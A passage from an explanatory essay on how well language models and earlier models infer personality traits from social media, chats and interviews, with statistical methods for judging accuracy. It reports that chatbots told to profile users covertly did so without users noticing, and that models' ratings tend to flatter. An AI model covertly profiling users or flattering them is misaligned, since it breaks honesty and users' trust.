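Two of the four results from models come from a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues, which Stachl and colleagues list among those likely to have overestimated their accuracy. Marengo and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported larger correlations, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. After they removed outliers, the pattern remained for agreeableness and neuroticism.

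Some of the social media studies share data, so counting them overstates how much independent evidence supports the figures. Kosinski, Schwartz and Park, for example, all used data from myPersonality, a personality quiz on Facebook. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of Facebook studies, used a statistical method that accounts for shared data, but no such method can show whether the results would hold for people who would never install such a quiz.

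A newer and broader meta-analysis, *Digital data and personality* (2024), combined 534 results from 42 studies of computer prediction and found an overall correlation of 0.30. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 therefore seems a fair summary for social media. Phone data seem to predict extraversion about as well, but most other traits less well.

### How often a model puts two people in the right order

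Pick two people at random and ask which of them is more extraverted. If the predictions and the questionnaire scores jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two variables), the model agrees with the questionnaire about the order with probability

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where the arcsine is in radians. With a correlation of 0 this gives 50%, with 0.3 about 60%, and with 0.4 about 63%. To get three pairs out of four right, a model would need a correlation of 0.71, well above anything in the table.

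The same paper can report much higher percentages for other attributes. Kosinski and colleagues could distinguish gay from straight men "in 88% of cases", which means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. For openness, the correlation of 0.43 corresponds to correctly picking the more open of two random people about 64% of the time. News stories that lead with the 88% figure and then mention personality can make readers think the model predicts traits much better than it does.

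### What an unreliable questionnaire hides

Some of a model's apparent errors are really the questionnaire's. People misread items, answer in a hurry or happen to be in a bad mood, and no model could predict that from their Likes. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error of this kind. Researchers often estimate it by giving people the same questionnaire twice and correlating the two sets of scores. They can then estimate how well the predictions would correlate with a questionnaire free of random error:

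$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of the questionnaire}}}$$

(The full formula divides by the square root of both measures' reliabilities multiplied together. When the aim is to judge a model's actual predictions, it is better to leave the model's own reliability out, since its errors are part of what is being judged.)

The correction matters most for short questionnaires. The openness score that Kosinski and colleagues used had a retest correlation of only 0.50. Dividing the raw correlation of 0.43 by the square root of 0.50 gives about 0.61, so the raw figure understates how informative the Likes were about openness.

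Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test score, because the model's correlation of 0.43 is close to the test's retest correlation of 0.50. The two figures are close partly because the test was short, with twenty items spread over five traits, or about four for openness. By the same formula, a test with a reliability of 0.50 correlates with the trait at about 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the Likes, so the Likes are fairly close in accuracy to a weak test. For the other traits, the model's correlations were about half the retest correlations.

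Correcting for measurement error in the questionnaire would barely raise the correlation between agreeableness and its prediction from phone data. Even if the 300-item questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.50, which would be very low for its length, the correlation would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07.

Corrected figures can be too high. Retest correlations fall partly because people really change, so a researcher who treats all of that change as error will correct too much. The formula also accounts only for random error. If some people present themselves as kinder than they are, both in their posts and on the questionnaire, this raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further.

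### Do computers judge people better than their friends do?

The best-known claim in this field comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study used data from 86,220 myPersonality volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. A model's trait predictions from Likes correlated with these self-reports at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends. Quartz's *Facebook data know you better than your own mother* reported that the model beat everyone except spouses with 227 Likes, the average number, and beat spouses too with 300 or more.

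By the pair-ordering formula, the model would put about 69 out of 100 pairs in the right order and the friends about 66, a smaller lead than the headlines suggest. The friends were also at a disadvantage because, as Quartz pointed out, they answered only 10 items, two for each trait, while the volunteers answered 100 about themselves.

Youyou and colleagues partly allowed for this. They corrected the correlations for the unreliability of the questionnaires but assumed that the model's predictions had no measurement error, which works against the model. Because of the correction, 0.56 can't be compared directly with the uncorrected correlations from 2013. The correction also can't supply information that the friends had no chance to report. If both items on extraversion were about parties, a friend couldn't report that the teacher takes charge in staff meetings, while the teacher herself had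 20 items in which to report it.

The model also had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to thousands of self-reports, so it had learned how people with certain Likes tend to answer this questionnaire. The friends had no such training, and they may not have been trying to guess the volunteers' answers. If a friend correctly rates the teacher as less patient than she rates herself, that rating lowers the friend's accuracy score.

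The comparison with colleagues, relatives and spouses is even less direct. Those benchmarks came from an earlier meta-analysis, so most of the people the model supposedly outperformed had never rated any of these volunteers.

The model's trait scores predicted some outcomes, such as substance use and political attitudes, better than the friends' ratings did. This is stronger evidence for the model because it doesn't rely on the personality questionnaire as the criterion. But the model computed its trait scores from Likes, and a Like for Barack Obama reveals something about a person's politics whatever her personality, so the scores could include some of that information.

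*Digital data and personality* suggests that human raters are more accurate than computers. In the studies of human raters that it combined, correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, compared with 0.30 for computers. This comparison isn't fair either, since the people, the data and the questionnaires differed. Overall, the evidence supports the more modest claim that a model given plenty of Likes can predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire about as well as a friend who fills in a very short form.

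### Useful for a crowd, vague about one person

Suppose an advertiser has predictions of extraversion for a million people, and the predictions correlate at 0.4 with their questionnaire scores. It sends an offer for group holidays to the 100,000 people with the highest predictions. If the scores follow normal distributions, those people will average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in extraversion, a clear improvement on choosing at random. About 23% of them will be less extraverted than average, but for the advertiser this means only some wasted offers.

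Now suppose the teacher is one of the million, and that her prediction is one standard deviation above the average prediction. The best estimate of her questionnaire score is *r* times that distance, so 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. The uncertainty around the estimate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sqrt{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.92$$

compared with 1 if the model knew nothing about her. The prediction has reduced the uncertainty by about 8%. Her actual score has a 95% chance of lying between 1.4 standard deviations below the mean and 2.2 above it, which runs from about the 8th percentile to the 99th.

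*Toward Psychoinformatics* notes the same weakness in the predictions from Likes, which were less successful for individuals. A chatbot with equally weak evidence could honestly tell the teacher that she is somewhat more likely than not to be more outgoing than average. If it left out the probability and told people with her prediction that they were more outgoing than average, it would be wrong about one in three of them.

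## Language models' trait estimates compared with questionnaires

Researchers had to fit a model to thousands of completed questionnaires before they could predict personality from Likes. A language model doesn't require this step. A researcher can paste the teacher's messages into a prompt, ask for a score on each of the Big Five traits, and get the scores within seconds. She can check how well such scores agree with self-reports by collecting messages and completed questionnaires from several hundred other people.

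### How researchers ask for a score

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) used a very simple prompt that told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" from 1 to 5 and return only the numbers. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting because the prompt includes no examples of texts with the correct scores.

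Peters and Matz used the latest 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 users of myPersonality, the app behind much of the research on Likes. They submitted 20 updates at a time, because the models could read only a limited amount at once, and averaged the scores. They made each request three times and averaged those results too, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

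Other researchers have extended this method. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Some prompts describe each trait at length, and others have the model fill in questionnaire items on the person's behalf. Fine-tuning is a bigger change because it trains the model further on texts paired with real questionnaire scores. Researchers then have to test the model on people who weren't in its training data, as with the models based on Likes.

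### Facebook posts and conversations

GPT-4's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.31 on average and GPT-3.5's at 0.27. Correlations for single traits ranged from 0.22 to 0.33. At a correlation of 0.31, GPT-4 would rank about 60 of 100 pairs of people in the same order as their self-reports. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the best models fitted to Facebook posts, but nobody had trained it for this task, so it must have learned something about how personality shows in writing.

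Unlike a model that only reads status updates, a chatbot can ask the person questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then filled in a 60-item questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. They instructed one version to work out the user's Big Five traits without making the conversation feel like an assessment, and another to get to know the user. The third had only the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Afterwards, GPT-4 scored each user from the transcript.

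| The chatbot's task | Mean correlation | Lowest and highest | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess personality | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 | about 65 of 100 |
| Get acquainted | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 | about 57 of 100 |
| Act as an assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 | about 54 of 100 |

The researchers also told half the users to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked, but the instructions made no significant difference. With three chatbots and two sets of instructions, each of the six groups had about 94 people, so a single correlation could easily be off by 0.2. The differences between the three chatbots' averages are more reliable.

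The teacher's chats about lesson plans and running most resemble the chats with the assistant. GPT-4 could infer very little about a person's traits from fifteen such messages, but the teacher has written far more.

Users, who never saw a profile, rated how natural, pleasant and engaging their conversation was. Their ratings didn't differ systematically between the chatbot that assessed them and the one that only got acquainted, so a pleasant conversation didn't indicate an accurate profile. Enjoyment and accuracy were still somewhat related, because the assistant did worst on both. Peters and colleagues conclude that developers can steer a conversation towards personality without putting users off. This also means that users may not notice when a chatbot is profiling them.

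### Interviews and diaries

Later tests used longer and more personal texts, with very mixed results. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults about their recent experiences, 518 of whom had completed the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two items per trait. The researchers gave the interviews to GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model from Meta and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The correlations between the models' estimates and the questionnaire scores were no higher than 0.27, and some were negative.

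The way the researchers prepared the transcripts may have made the models' estimates worse. They removed punctuation and "stopwords", which are very common words such as "the". Their software's standard English stopword list also includes "not", so "I was not nervous" could have reached the model as "nervous". But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini did no better when the same team gave it the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*).

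They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice, on 80% of the participants, and tested it on the rest:

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | GPT-4.1 mini, first fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 mini, second fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

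A correlation of 0.72 is remarkably high for a questionnaire with two items per trait, but differences between groups of participants could explain it. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, adults who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students and members of the community. The interview questions differed between the studies, so a model could tell from a transcript which study it came from. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by recognising which participants were firefighters, even if it couldn't tell which firefighters were more conscientious than others.

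This suspicion fits the results of a simpler model, which predicted conscientiousness at 0.58 when trained on only 82 people, while the same kind of model trained on 414 people reached only 0.48. A model can probably learn what firefighters talk about from 82 interviews, but it is unlikely to learn the subtle signs of conscientiousness from so few. Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings may partly explain why more data didn't help. Calculating correlations separately within each of the five groups would show whether the suspicion is right.

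Zero-shot prompting worked much better in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which gives a criterion besides the personality questionnaire.

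The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* puts the number of participants at just over 160 and suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. But as it later acknowledges, the researchers did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison is with levels of agreement found in other studies.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports a similar figure for mental health. Models' ratings of psychiatric symptoms correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier meta-analyses had found between self-reports and ratings by people who knew the person.

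The same method worked for diaries but failed for interviews. One possible reason, noted by Zhu and colleagues, is that people in the diary research could talk about anything, while their own participants answered set questions. But the diary research also used different models, participants and questionnaires, and any of these differences could have mattered.

No published study appears to have compared trait estimates from a model released in 2026 with questionnaire results, so the low correlations above may be a poor guide to what current models can do. The most recent model named in the interview research is GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. The study described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, from November 2026, used older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

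### Accuracy in categories

Some researchers sort people into categories such as "low" and "high" and report how often the model picks the right one. These percentages look simple, but they are easy to misinterpret.

Desmarais, in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported for Euronews that a model detected personality traits with up to 61% accuracy. The ETH Zurich study behind the article is *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* by Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026). They collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and classified the users with a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, rather than asking a chatbot to assess them.

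The classifier chose among three classes for each trait, which Desmarais doesn't mention. If the classes were equal in size, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and 61% would be impressive. But if 55% of users were in one class, a model could reach 55% accuracy by putting everyone there, and 61% would be a small improvement. Neither Desmarais's article nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the largest class for each trait (the majority-class baseline), so readers can't tell from them how good 61% is.

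The abstract gives one comparison: for extraversion, in chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline. This is a relative improvement, so a baseline of 33% would mean an accuracy of about 48%. According to Desmarais, however, the model was best at agreeableness and emotional stability. Accuracy on a trait can be high without much improvement over the baseline, since a trait is easy to guess when most users fall into one class.

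Zhu and colleagues also sorted their interview scores into low, moderate and high, and counted how often the model was at most one category away from the questionnaire. One version of the Llama model achieved this for every participant on three of the five traits. That sounds excellent, but anyone who rates everybody "moderate" will do the same, and this version had indeed put most people there. A better measure is Cohen's kappa,

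$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of exact matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model and the questionnaire use each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. The highest value for any model and trait was 0.11.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested how well GPT-4 and four small open models could classify each trait as present or absent from student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. For conscientiousness, 18% of the Reddit posts counted as "present", so a model that always answered "absent" would have been right 82% of the time.

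To catch such models, the researchers calculated a score called F1 separately for "present" and "absent". It combines precision, the share of a model's "present" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the truly "present" texts that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that always answers "absent" scores 0 for "present". Only 13 of the 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and data set reached 0.5 for both answers, and the best scored about 0.6. This is a low standard for the essays, where the two classes were almost equal in size and a coin toss would score about 0.5 on each. In most of the failures, the model gave one answer far too often.

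The test was harsh, though. Half the Reddit posts had 25 words or fewer, which is too little for anyone to judge. The basic prompt for the open models included an instruction to evaluate the text and not the person, because models often refuse to assess people. GPT-4 was instructed to answer "present" for moderate or high levels of a trait, but the Reddit labels counted only high scorers as having it. We learn from the results that a short prompt can fail badly, but we learn little about what a strong model could infer from a long text.

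### What raises or lowers accuracy

Asking about personality made the clearest difference among the conditions that researchers have compared. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, telling the chatbot to assess the user's traits, rather than to get acquainted, doubled the average correlation with questionnaire scores. Matšenas and colleagues also used questions written to bring out particular traits and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58, though with only 33 people.

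More text improves a model's estimates at first, but the gains can level off. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words they rose to as much as 0.22, but the complete interviews, about 3,000 words on average, did no better. Peters and Matz also found that most correlations were near their maximum well before the models had read all 200 updates. If a model misinterprets a cue, it will repeat the error when the cue recurs. Chat histories may be different, since the ETH Zurich classifier did best with longer ones.

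The topic matters because people show different traits in different situations. One interviewee had just had a week full of recruitment events, group activities and meetings with friends. The model gave this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but their questionnaire score was 2.0. The model had treated an unusual week as typical, as the teacher's chatbot may have done with a single complaint to a landlord.

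Spreading the text over a longer period should reduce such errors. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two separate years of posts. The scores, averaged across both years and both models, had correlations with self-reports ranging from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion after adjusting for age and sex. Averaging helped only a little, since the correlation for extraversion was already 0.19 using the most recent year alone.

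The questionnaire had only two items per trait, so some of the disagreement came from error in the questionnaire. After correction for this error, the correlations were 0.18 to 0.31.

Having a model work through questionnaire items sometimes seems to improve its trait estimates. In experiments from 2023 that Di Cursi and colleagues review, GPT-3 usually did worse than an older regression model, except with some prompts that contained questionnaire items. Zhu and colleagues cite similar gains for GPT-3.5 from a method that uses the items as reasoning steps. But when the models in the 2025 interview study predicted the ten BFI-10 items directly, the highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy".

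General instructions to reason step by step did not consistently help there. They also reduced agreement between models on trait scores from 0.54–0.76 to 0.11–0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Fine-tuning usually works better than prompting, even if the figure of 0.72 is too high. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* used a large sample of written answers and found that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers tailored the scoring more closely to the task. Zero-shot models did worst. Fine-tuned models, like those based on Likes, have the advantage of being trained on other people's answers to the questionnaire.

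### Scores that are too favourable, or too low

Several researchers have found that ChatGPT's estimates are too positive. In a 2024 experiment by Derner and colleagues, which Di Cursi and colleagues describe, 155 Czech participants each wrote a cover letter, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-4 often rated the writers "high" on traits and rarely "low", and it was less accurate than the human raters and the writers' partners. GPT-3 similarly tended to predict high openness and low neuroticism. In the interviews, all four models rated far too many people "high" in agreeableness and conscientiousness.

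This could come from the texts, since people try to look conscientious in cover letters, or from developers training chatbots to be agreeable. According to Mainz University, chatbots describe themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than people describe themselves, but that doesn't show that they overestimate these traits in others.

But the bias isn't universal. For Facebook users, Peters and Matz found that both GPT models underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overestimated neuroticism. Marengo and colleagues also found that estimates of agreeableness and conscientiousness were too low. Perhaps people complain more on Facebook than in an interview. The interviewees had also rated themselves unusually low on both traits, below the midpoint of the scale, which made it easy for a model to rate them too highly.

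Di Cursi and colleagues use "positive bias" differently, to mean a tendency to answer that a trait is present. Their longer prompts, which described each trait in detail, produced this bias. A model with this bias could call too many people neurotic, so the bias can make a profile less favorable.

If a model rates everyone too high or too low by the same amount, the correlation with questionnaire scores doesn't change, but the scores can be badly wrong. In the Italian study, the models' combined scores for conscientiousness ranked people slightly better than chance, but they were off by an average of 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, almost as much as random numbers (2.05). Giving every user the group's average score would have been more accurate than either. Its mean squared error would have been at most about 3.3, compared with 5.2 for the models. (That limit comes from subtracting the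 variance of random numbers spread evenly from 1 to 7, which is at least 3, from their mean squared error of 6.26.)

### Confidence

Even a model that often guesses would be useful if its stated confidence showed which estimates were guesses. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, asked the model how confident it was in its estimates. According to Matšenas and colleagues, its stated confidence did not match its accuracy well. Di Cursi and colleagues add that asking for confidence made the estimates worse.

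A little arithmetic shows how rarely high confidence could be justified. Suppose a model's scores correlate with a questionnaire at 0.4 and both follow normal distributions. For someone whose predicted score is $z$ standard deviations above average, the probability that the questionnaire also puts them above average is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r z}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this to reach 90%, $z$ has to be about 2.9, which is true of roughly one person in 600. For everyone else predicted to be above average, an honest model would have to be less sure than that. A chatbot that tells most of its users that they are "clearly" conscientious must therefore be overconfident, unless it is far more accurate than the models in these studies.

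Language models are sometimes better at judging their own guesses. When Claude Fable 5.2 guessed who wrote anonymous texts, its stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. But that result is much newer and comes from a much stronger model, and the question of who wrote a text has a definite right answer. It is not yet known whether current models can judge their trait estimates as well.

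Getting the same result each time a model regenerates a person's profile doesn't show that the profile is accurate. When GPT-4.1 mini scored 50 of the interviews three times, its conscientiousness scores had perfect reliability (1.00), but the highest correlation with self-reports for that trait was 0.25.

Agreement between different models is only slightly more informative. For the Italian Facebook users, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, far more strongly than either correlated with self-reports. Marengo and colleagues take this as a sign that both models use similar cues relevant to personality. The cues do seem to be similar, but the agreement doesn't show that they are relevant to personality. If both models had learned from the internet that people who post party photos are extraverted, they would agree whether or not that was true. Averaging several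 models, which gave Wright and colleagues their best results, reduces the errors that differ between models but not the ones they share.

### What agreement with self-reports leaves open

When a chatbot's task was to assess personality, its scores correlated at 0.44 with those from a questionnaire. The model may have inferred the traits from indirect signs, or people may have told it about them directly. A chatbot assessing extraversion will probably ask whether someone enjoys parties, and a typical questionnaire includes much the same question. If so, the correlation partly measures how consistently people answer the same question twice.

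That is fine for a company that wants to replace a questionnaire with a friendlier conversation, but it isn't evidence that the model can infer anything the user hasn't said. The correlation of 0.117 from ordinary use of an assistant may be more relevant to that question, though it is much weaker. Streams of thought and diaries fall somewhere in between, because people who talk freely about their day may well mention that they are shy or disorganised.

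A researcher could measure how much this matters by having one model mark every sentence in which people describe their own character, deleting those sentences, and having another model score what remains. As a control, she would delete an equal number of other sentences instead, since shorter texts lower accuracy anyway. If the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.15 without the self-descriptions, but only to 0.40 without the other sentences, most of the agreement would have come from the self-descriptions.

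Flattering self-presentation can affect both the text and the questionnaire, and deleting sentences wouldn't remove it. If a fifth of the variation in questionnaire scores and a fifth of the variation in the model's scores came from how favourably people present themselves, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.2 even if the model had learned nothing else about anyone. Many of the correlations in this section are no larger than that.

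Ratings by friends are less affected by such self-presentation, and Peters and Matz had them for 68 of their Facebook users. GPT-4's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.28 on average, about as well as with self-reports, but with 68 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.49. For conscientiousness, the models agreed with the friends better than either agreed with the users themselves. The friends and the models may both have seen something the users didn't, or they may have agreed because they drew on the same status updates, which the friends could probably read.

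Zhu and colleagues put the limit plainly when they describe such scores as predictions of self-reported traits, not measurements of personality itself.

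## How much base rates and stereotypes explain

A chatbot could write a fairly accurate profile of the teacher without reading any of her messages. Suppose it writes ten statements that are each true of 85% of people. On average, 8.5 of them will be true of a randomly chosen reader. If the statements are unrelated, all ten will be true of about one reader in five, and at least nine will be true of more than half.

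### Accuracy above a baseline

To measure what a profile adds, a researcher can subtract the accuracy that anyone could reach without information about the reader, called the baseline, and divide by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A skill of 1 means everything in the profile is correct, 0 means the profile is no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it is worse. The ten-statement profile has an accuracy of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.85, so its skill is 0. Another profile might contain only statements that are true of half the population, such as "You talk more than the average person", with 65% of them correct. Its skill is (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.3. Most readers would probably prefer the first profile because it has fewer errors, but only the second contains information specific to them.

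The baseline for a statement in a profile is the share of people for whom it is true. A model can therefore be wrong most of the time and still show some skill. If 5% of people have seriously considered joining a religious order, and the model is right about 30% of the users it says have done so, its skill is about 0.26. When a model has to answer yes or no for everyone, the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

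In 1955 the psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleague Albert Rosen argued that a clinical test should count as efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They found that most published tests were difficult or impossible to evaluate, partly because researchers almost never reported base rates.

*Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956) showed that using a test with some validity can still increase the number of mistakes. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are psychotic, and a test sign flags 85% of them but also 15% of the other patients. A clinician who follows the sign will make 150 mistakes, missing 15 psychotic patients and mislabelling 135 others. A clinician who ignores the sign and calls nobody psychotic will make only 100. By the formula above, the sign has a skill of −0.5. It carries some information, since 39% of the flagged patients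 are psychotic compared with 10% of all patients, but not enough to justify calling a flagged patient psychotic.

A positive finding is more likely to be right than wrong only if

$$\frac{P}{1-P} > \frac{f}{h}$$

where $P$ is the base rate, $h$ is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, and $f$ is the share of people without the trait whom it flags. The same rule applies to a chatbot that tells users they have an uncommon trait. If one user in ten has an intense fear of rejection, the chatbot has to flag people who have the fear more than nine times as often as people who don't. Otherwise most of the users it tells will not have it. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which Meehl thought was usually reasonable for describing traits, though not always for diagnosis.)

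Meehl also proposed the name "Barnum effect" in this paper, borrowing from a colleague who had compared psychologists' reports to the patter of the showman P. T. Barnum. He applied it to reports that fit patients because they are trivial, and that hide riskier inferences, which may be wrong, among statements that are almost certain to be true. People often leave out the second part of this definition. If a chatbot's profile contains one wrong inference and nine statements that are each true of 95% of people, it will still be about 86% accurate on average.

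### What an overall match mixes together

Trait scores raise the same problem, but it is harder to see. In the 1950s, researchers often had a judge fill in a questionnaire as another person would, and took the closeness of the two sets of answers as a measure of empathy. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that this measure mixes several abilities, only some of which involve knowing anything about the individual. (Psychologists usually cite the journal version, from 1955.)

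Let $d_{oi}$ be the judge's error for person $o$ on item $i$, meaning the predicted answer minus the real one. A bar means an average, taken over whichever subscript a dot has replaced. For $N$ people and $k$ items, the mean squared error then splits exactly into four parts:

$$\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{o,i} d_{oi}^2 = \bar d_{\cdot\cdot}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_o(\bar d_{o\cdot}-\bar d_{\cdot\cdot})^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i(\bar d_{\cdot i}-\bar d_{\cdot\cdot})^2 + \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{o,i}(d_{oi}-\bar d_{o\cdot}-\bar d_{\cdot i}+\bar d_{\cdot\cdot})^2$$

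(This is Cronbach's formula divided by the number of items and rewritten in terms of errors.) The four parts, in order, are:

| Component | What the judge needs to know | A mistake that increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high people's answers are overall | Scoring everyone too high on everything |
| Differential elevation | Whose answers are higher than other people's overall | Missing that one person agrees with nearly every item |
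| Stereotype accuracy | Which items get high answers from people in general | Expecting people to call themselves more anxious than kind |
| Differential accuracy | How one person's pattern of answers differs from the usual pattern | Missing that the teacher is less frank than most people |

The term "stereotype accuracy" is slightly misleading, because it means knowledge of people in general, not of any social group. A judge can score well on it, and on elevation, without meeting the people being judged.

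Cronbach illustrated the method with eight candidates for interviewing jobs at Cornell University, who interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers. Their predictions followed the average answers closely, with a mean correlation of 0.74, but the correlations for differences between individuals were generally low. Cronbach noted that eight people are too few to generalise from, but later research with much larger groups found the same pattern.

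He also worked out how strongly a judge should distinguish between people. Suppose the judge gets the group's average right, and her predictions correlate at $r$ with the real scores, which have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the spread of her predictions is $s$ times the real spread, then

$$\text{mean squared error} = \sigma^2(1 + s^2 - 2rs)$$

which is smallest when $s = r$. Take a teacher who estimates her pupils' IQs, with a standard deviation of 16, and whose estimates correlate at 0.4 with their real scores. If she spreads her estimates as widely as the pupils really differ, her typical error (the square root of the formula) is 17.5 points. She would do better to give every pupil the average, for a typical error of 16. Her best choice is to keep her ranking of the pupils but shrink the spread to 6.4 points, which brings the error down to 14.7.

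A chatbot at this level of accuracy could therefore describe one user as exceptionally organised and another as chaotic, rank them correctly, and still be further from the truth than if it had called both average.

### A correlation of 0.96 with someone the model has never met

Some researchers compare a whole profile by correlating a person's predicted scores with their real ones across the five traits. The table shows the average scores of an imaginary population on a five-point scale, along with one person's real scores. The last row is a deliberately bad profile of that person, which places them 0.2 points below average wherever they are really 0.2 points above, and vice versa.

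| | O | C | E | A | N | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | |
| The average profile | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.96 |
| The reversed profile | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.73 |

The average profile correlates almost perfectly with the person's, although it would be the same for anyone else. Even the reversed profile has a correlation of 0.73, much higher than those in most research on language models, because it still has agreeableness well above neuroticism, as most people do. Someone with a more unusual personality would have a lower correlation with the average profile, perhaps even a negative one, but by definition most people aren't very unusual.

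The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz developed a way to separate the two kinds of accuracy, called the social accuracy model. In a simplified form of the version that *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* uses, a judge's rating of one person on item $i$ is

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Norm}_i + \beta_2\,(\text{Self}_i - \text{Norm}_i) + e_i$$

where $\text{Norm}_i$ is people's average self-rating on the item, $\text{Self}_i$ is this person's self-rating and $e_i$ is error. The slope $\beta_1$ measures normative accuracy, and $\beta_2$ measures distinctive accuracy. For the average profile in the table, $\beta_1$ is 1 and $\beta_2$ is 0. For the reversed profile, $\beta_1$ is still 1 but $\beta_2$ is −1, which exposes the mistake that the correlation of 0.73 concealed.

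In that experiment, 547 students had two- or three-minute conversations with one another and then rated each other's personalities. The normative slope was 0.82 and the distinctive slope 0.09, so first impressions contained some real information about individuals, but very little. If a student considered herself two points shyer than average on the seven-point scale, a new acquaintance would rate her less than 0.2 points shyer than other people.

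A judge can have a high normative slope without knowing what people are like. People describe themselves mostly in favourable terms, so a judge who rates everyone favourably will come close to the average profile. To account for this, the researchers had 30 other students rate how desirable each item was and added those ratings to the equation. They also changed the criterion to a combination of self-reports and ratings by friends or relatives. The judges' ratings followed both what is desirable and what is typical, and the distinctive slope was still only 0.12. A researcher who evaluates a chatbot should also adjust for desirability, since chatbots tend to flatter.

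### Predicting the average person

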